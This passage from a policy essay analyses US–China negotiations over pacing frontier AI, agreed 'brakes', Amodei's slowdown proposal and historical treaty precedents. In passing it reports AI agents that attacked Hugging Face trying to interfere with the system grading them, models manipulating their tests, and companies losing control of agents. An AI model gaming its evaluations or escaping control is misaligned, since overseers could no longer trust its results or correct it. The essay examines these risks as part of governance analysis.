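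The Center for American Progress turned the idea into an agenda for the September talks. It proposed a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on AI control, and a joint statement by the presidents. It also proposed that the two sides define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow down. The definition matters most because, without it, the other four items would not require either side to slow down.

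Agreeing on a speed would be very hard, since the country behind would fear staying there. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would have the two governments agree on when to brake instead. Wagman, who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, suggests warning signs such as:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
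- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing

Developers would slow or pause specified work when a model seemed likely to gain a dangerous ability before the safeguards against it were ready. Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect and aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that compliance is the better choice.

An agreement to stop at agreed warning signs has a political advantage because neither country has to give anything up at first, and each government can sign hoping it will never have to stop. But the leading country's companies would probably reach the warning signs first. If only those companies had to stop, the agreement would help the country that is behind, and if both countries had to stop, it would preserve the leader's lead.

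Some of the warning signs that would trigger a slowdown may also have appeared already. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to interfere with the system that graded them, and AI is doing more of the research at the leading companies. Negotiators would have to choose between slowing AI development almost immediately and setting the thresholds above the level of today's models.

Neither pacing nor agreed brakes fit the usual choice between narrow deals and a comprehensive treaty:

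| Proposal | Scope | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | AI incidents | Slight |
| Agreed brakes | Dangerous steps in frontier development | None at first, great once a warning sign appears |
| Pacing | The speed of frontier development | Great |
| MIRI draft | AI development as a whole | Very great |

Agreed brakes and pacing each deal with one subject, as the 1987 missile treaty did, so negotiators could leave out Taiwan, tariffs and most uses of AI. Either approach would still change the two countries' behavior far more than any AI understanding they have reached so far. Both also address the objection that hotlines do not affect the race, without the research bans and worldwide chip register that a full halt requires. A pacing deal that lasted for years might still need some of those controls as algorithms improved.

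### What the company leaders offered

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed slowing AI progress in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination could be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and wrote that this pacing does not mean halting model training.

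Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the plan to his own proposal for an industry standards body, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of a model inside a company.

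The September commitments therefore included more oversight but no specific reduction in speed. Anthropic took a more concrete step on 30 November by postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the American lead if Trump is right that the lead is one to two years. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei called the company's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

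Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. If a company produced such a model every six months and the wait delayed each successor by the full 90 days, each generation would take nine months. The actual delay would be shorter because its staff could keep working with older models. Amodei prefers to let regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, instead of capping computing power. He did not suggest specific levels.

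Some people don't trust the leading AI company to decide how fast AI should be developed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could protect its position. This suspicion is reasonable, though a delay that applies only to Anthropic would give its rivals time to catch up.

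The leaders' plan also gives China little reason to agree to it. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" and considers a global agreement to pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. China would be slowing down under terms meant to keep it behind. It might want something in return, such as the trade concessions that Salib and Goldstein's approach could include.

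### How Washington and Beijing responded

The Trump administration had ruled out a pause before the essay appeared. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." After the essay, Trump attacked the call to slow down, although NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he and Amodei agree on keeping China from catching up. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded indirectly, saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

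Shortly before Bessent spoke, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two conditions for AI talks: the two sides must separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and Washington must first prove that any rules bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, since it has held back American models while leaving Chinese open-weight ones alone. This is too generous, because the post also asked for public rules and outside audits. The administration has kept its testing framework secret, and the audit requirement in the Illinois law does not take effect until January 2028.

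China's foreign ministry publicly responded to Amodei by complaining about "fear-mongering". Yet in a safety framework released that month, Chinese authorities listed self-improving AI as a risk and asked developers to check safety during training, according to The Indian Express. The framework is only guidance, so it does not oblige Chinese companies to slow down.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they took up only the least demanding parts of the pacing agenda, the incident channel and the dialogue. They did not publish a definition of a genuine security threat or a commitment to slow down. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an event planned for 23 November, still focused mainly on the channel and the dialogue.

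Bessent's stated reason for refusing to pause would disappear if China offered to pause too. But a country that is behind has little reason to make that offer first, especially while the United States keeps tightening chip controls.

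## Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Neither the incident channel nor the dialogue slows anyone down, so their defenders often present them as first steps. After the September talks in New York, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Chen thought later meetings could cover harder subjects, such as distillation and the use of AI as a weapon. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that Bessent has suggested the talks could later cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents.

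*The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a paper on climate agreements from the American think tank C2ES, argues that few international systems start out complete. Most grow broader and deeper as their members gain confidence in one another and in the system. The paper adds that early agreements can produce data and trained staff that later ones need.

The opposite theory is that a small deal satisfies the demand for action, so no larger one follows. The leaders have something to announce, the public worries less, and officials fill their time with meetings. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*.

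### Why states keep easy promises

In the early 1990s, scholars known as the managerial school found that states mostly keep their agreements, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They blamed most breaches on vague texts, weak administration, or social and economic changes that governments couldn't control. They recommended consultation, technical help and transparency rather than penalties. If they were right, Washington and Beijing could start with easy deals and use the same methods to maintain harder ones.

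Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the findings on compliance but not the lesson drawn from them. They imagined a school board member who supports cuts to music funding. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and in a district that made no cuts. Both counts are about the same, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose which treaties to join, so a good compliance record may show only that they avoid difficult commitments.

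Three political scientists compared treaties by their depth to account for some being harder to comply with than others. They argued that deeper agreements make cheating more tempting and therefore need stronger enforcement.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why. In each round, a country does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Suppose that restraint harms the country that exercises it and benefits its rival. A country that cheats avoids that harm for a year. Its rival then suspends the deal for some years, and neither benefits from it during that time. Each country values a gain next year at 80% of the same gain this year. All the numbers are invented.

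| Deal | Yearly cost of own restraint | Yearly benefit from rival's restraint | Net gain a year | Suspension needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 year |
| Moderate | 6 | 10 | 4 | 3 years |
| Deep | 18 | 24 | 6 | 7 years |
| Very deep | 40 | 48 | 8 | No length is enough |

Under the moderate deal, a country that cheats saves 6. If it then loses the net gain of 4 a year, the total loss at today's value is 3.2 after one year, 5.8 after two and 7.8 after three, so the loss must last three years to outweigh the saving. Under the very deep deal, a country that cheats saves 40, while losing 8 a year forever amounts to only 32. Neither country could therefore trust the other to keep the very deep deal, even though both would gain most from it.

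Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Slow detection makes cheating harder to deter. If the rival needed two years to notice cheating, the moderate deal would require a suspension of nine years instead of three, and no suspension would be long enough to sustain the deep deal. These results also depend on the assumption that there is always another round. A government that expected a year of cheating to give it a permanent lead in AI would have little reason to fear what its rival did afterwards.

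Some of the history that Downs and colleagues collected fits this pattern well. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded a lot and had no effective enforcement, and they report that Japan broke it systematically and often secretly. Limits on oil discharges by tankers failed for more than twenty years. In 1978, governments agreed to require tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port far more easily than they could check a discharge at sea. Ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

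The 1987 missile treaty and START fit less well because they made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system explains these cuts. This explanation fits START, signed in 1991, better than the missile treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Deep agreements can therefore last without much punishment if restraint comes to require little sacrifice.

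### What Washington and Beijing would have done anyway

By this measure, the US–China understandings on AI are shallow. The Lima statement described a policy both governments already followed. The Shenzhen understanding could be deeper if it changed plans such as the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, but neither government appears to have announced any such change. Bessent's remark that the understanding has nothing to do with competition also suggests he doesn't expect the United States to lose any advantage because of it.

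The incident channel could have more depth than either statement, because each honest alert would probably be one the sender wouldn't otherwise have sent. Without the channel, Washington would have little reason to tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of its agents. The sender would give up little, mostly suffering embarrassment and revealing some technical information, so the deal resembles the slight one in the table. Each government could withhold its alerts if the other did, and that threat might be enough to enforce the agreement.

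The dialogue will have some depth only if it changes how engineers test models, rather than just letting each country present what it already does.

As War on the Rocks points out, these arrangements have no enforcement or verification. They hardly need any, so even if both governments use the channel faithfully for years, their record will be little evidence of whether they would keep a pacing deal, where the temptation to cheat would be much stronger.

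Frudd reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that might "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. The two countries could reach many more agreements on those terms without any of them becoming deep.

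### Four histories

**Nuclear tests.** The United States and the Soviet Union informally suspended nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961 and the Americans followed two weeks later. Public alarm about radioactive fallout then forced the governments to negotiate the test ban of 1963, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and the Cuban missile crisis added urgency. The main obstacle was inspection. Moscow offered two or three visits a year, and Washington wanted at least seven. Negotiators removed the need for on-site inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the ban, and they finished in 12 days, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

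What followed the Partial Test Ban Treaty can be read as supporting both theories. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2013). PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* reports that public pressure to end testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry, but it also credits the treaty with showing that arms control was feasible. Treaties on weapons in space, the spread of nuclear weapons and long-range missiles followed within nine years.

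For a long time, though, the agreements grew in number more than in depth. Downs and colleagues note that the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly its existing level and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of warheads and bombs rise by 50% to 70%. The superpowers did not agree to destroy a whole class of missiles until 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Governments adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it is still not in force.

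I doubt the 1963 treaty displaced a full ban, because the two sides were still far apart on inspections. The treaty probably did make it easier for them to keep testing.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and exchange information on the ozone layer, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage it. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to phase them out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

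Alarm at the discovery of the ozone hole helped governments reach agreement in Montreal, although scientists had not yet established the hole's cause. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes, which made it cheaper to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol required expert reviews at least every four years and let members tighten existing limits by vote, without a new treaty. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund added in 1990 paid poorer countries to switch.

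Downs and colleagues consider even this treaty shallow. They say most of the cuts came before governments ratified it, and they cite research finding that polluters were prepared to make them anyway. This doubt is reasonable for the limits agreed in 1987, but it applies less well to the later phase-out, especially in poorer countries that needed money to make the change.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Richard Nixon had already renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, so the United States gave up nothing it still wanted. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Members spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and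 would expose commercial and defense secrets.

A Biological Weapons Convention working group set up in 2022 is trying again. Its February 2026 session made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), which describes the convention's history as a "decades-long misfortune". The August session ended with a brief procedural report, and the next runs from 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026).

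The convention did help produce a deeper agreement on another subject, though that took 21 years. It obliged members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and in 1993 they signed a treaty that banned those weapons and created an inspectorate.

**Climate change.** The Kyoto Protocol was meant to lead to further rounds of binding cuts, but Keohane and Victor call its practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic". Emissions grew fastest in countries that had no obligations under it. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding successor. The Paris Agreement then made cooperation broader but less binding, through pledges that countries renew every five years. Solar power and batteries have become much cheaper since then, which has probably reduced emissions more than the legal obligations of Kyoto or Paris.

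### What helped agreements grow

| Condition | Nuclear tests | Ozone | Biological weapons | Climate | US–China AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | No | At least every four years | About every five years | Every five years since Paris | One meeting at a time |
| Shared data | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Planned |
| Standing body | No | Yes | A very small office | Yes | None of its own |
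| Cheaper alternative | Underground tests | Substitute chemicals | None | Clean energy, mostly after Paris | None yet |
| Shock | Fallout and Cuba | The ozone hole | None that led to inspections | No single event | Mythos and the 2026 break-ins |
| Deeper agreement | After 24 years | Within 3 years | Not on these weapons | Broader, with weaker duties | Too early to tell |

Four cases can't prove which conditions matter most, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows that regular reviews are not enough. Its members have held review conferences since 1980 without agreeing on verification. Useful reviews depend on facts, and the convention provides few facts and little means of collecting them. *BWC Article X* (2025) similarly argues that, without a protocol or institutional support, each government decides for itself what the convention's promise of peaceful cooperation in biology requires.

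A cheaper alternative to ozone-depleting chemicals probably helped the ozone agreements most. In the invented example, suppose a new technology reduced each country's loss from restraint under the deep deal from 18 to 6, while the benefit from the rival's restraint stayed at 24. Each country would then gain 18 a year, and the threat of a one-year suspension would then be enough to deter cheating.

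For AI, the equivalent would be a way to control powerful models without slowing developers much or making the models much less capable. Governments could then require it without asking their companies to give up much. But some alternatives defeat the purpose of a rule, as underground testing did. A cap on training would leave a similar loophole, because developers could still use existing models to do AI research.

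The US–China arrangements don't yet meet most of these conditions. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI exchange for November but no schedule after that. Bessent expects the two sides to share testing practices, but they have not published a plan for collecting data together. The dialogue also has no permanent office.

The same two governments can build an institution much faster when they want one, as they have done for trade. Trump and Xi agreed on a Board of Trade in May 2026, at the summit where they also discussed AI talks. By September it had agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls*. It held its inaugural meeting by video on 13 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal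 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported, and its farm group met ten days later. Trade is easier because both sides can measure their gains and had decades of trade talks to build on. Still, the AI dialogue could copy the board's structure, with a small permanent staff and working groups on incidents and testing.

A shock is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents were enough to restart talks, but not to produce limits on development. Kitsch Liao told VOA that he expects fatal AI mistakes to continue until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The ozone case suggests that a shock is more useful when officials are already at work. Governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before they learned of the ozone hole, so they already had a treaty to build on. This is a good argument for small AI agreements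 if they create something officials could use after a disaster, such as a tested method of verification.

### Whether there is time

C2ES favored gradual steps on climate because they were the most politically promising, but admitted that these steps might not cut emissions fast enough to avert catastrophe. The same objection is more serious for AI because the technology changes much faster than the climate does.

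The ozone agreements, the fastest of the four sequences, took 30 months to go from Vienna to the first limits in Montreal. If the United States and China moved at that speed from the September 2026 summit, they would agree on their first limits in March 2029. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would by then need about one eighty-eighth of the computing power they need now for the same results, so a compute cap that officials began drafting now would be obsolete before they signed it. At the speed of nuclear arms control, the two countries would reach their first deep agreement in 2050.

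The US and China have so far moved more slowly than the ozone negotiators did. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold AI talks, and 34 months passed before Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel.

A comprehensive treaty wouldn't necessarily be quicker. The Kyoto Protocol took eleven years from the start of negotiations to its entry into force. The 12 days of test-ban talks in 1963 followed years of failed ones, in which both sides had learned exactly where they disagreed. Small agreements could save time in the same way if they settled definitions or tried out inspections, but another general statement about human control would save very little.

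Governments can also write the next step into an agreement. Cihon and colleagues mention regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless its members renew it. The intervals would have to be months for AI, compared with up to four years for the ozone reviews. For example, technical staff from both countries could propose new thresholds every six months, and the old ones would lapse if the governments did nothing. This deadline would make it harder to stop at the first step, although a government that wanted to leave could let the agreement expire.

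Whether small agreements would lead to larger ones fast enough depends on the danger. An incident channel or an agreement against misuse can help as soon as it is operating, and officials can improve it later. Limits on frontier development have to be in place before anyone builds a system that people can't control. If such a system is only a few years away, a gradual route will probably be too slow at close to its historical speed.
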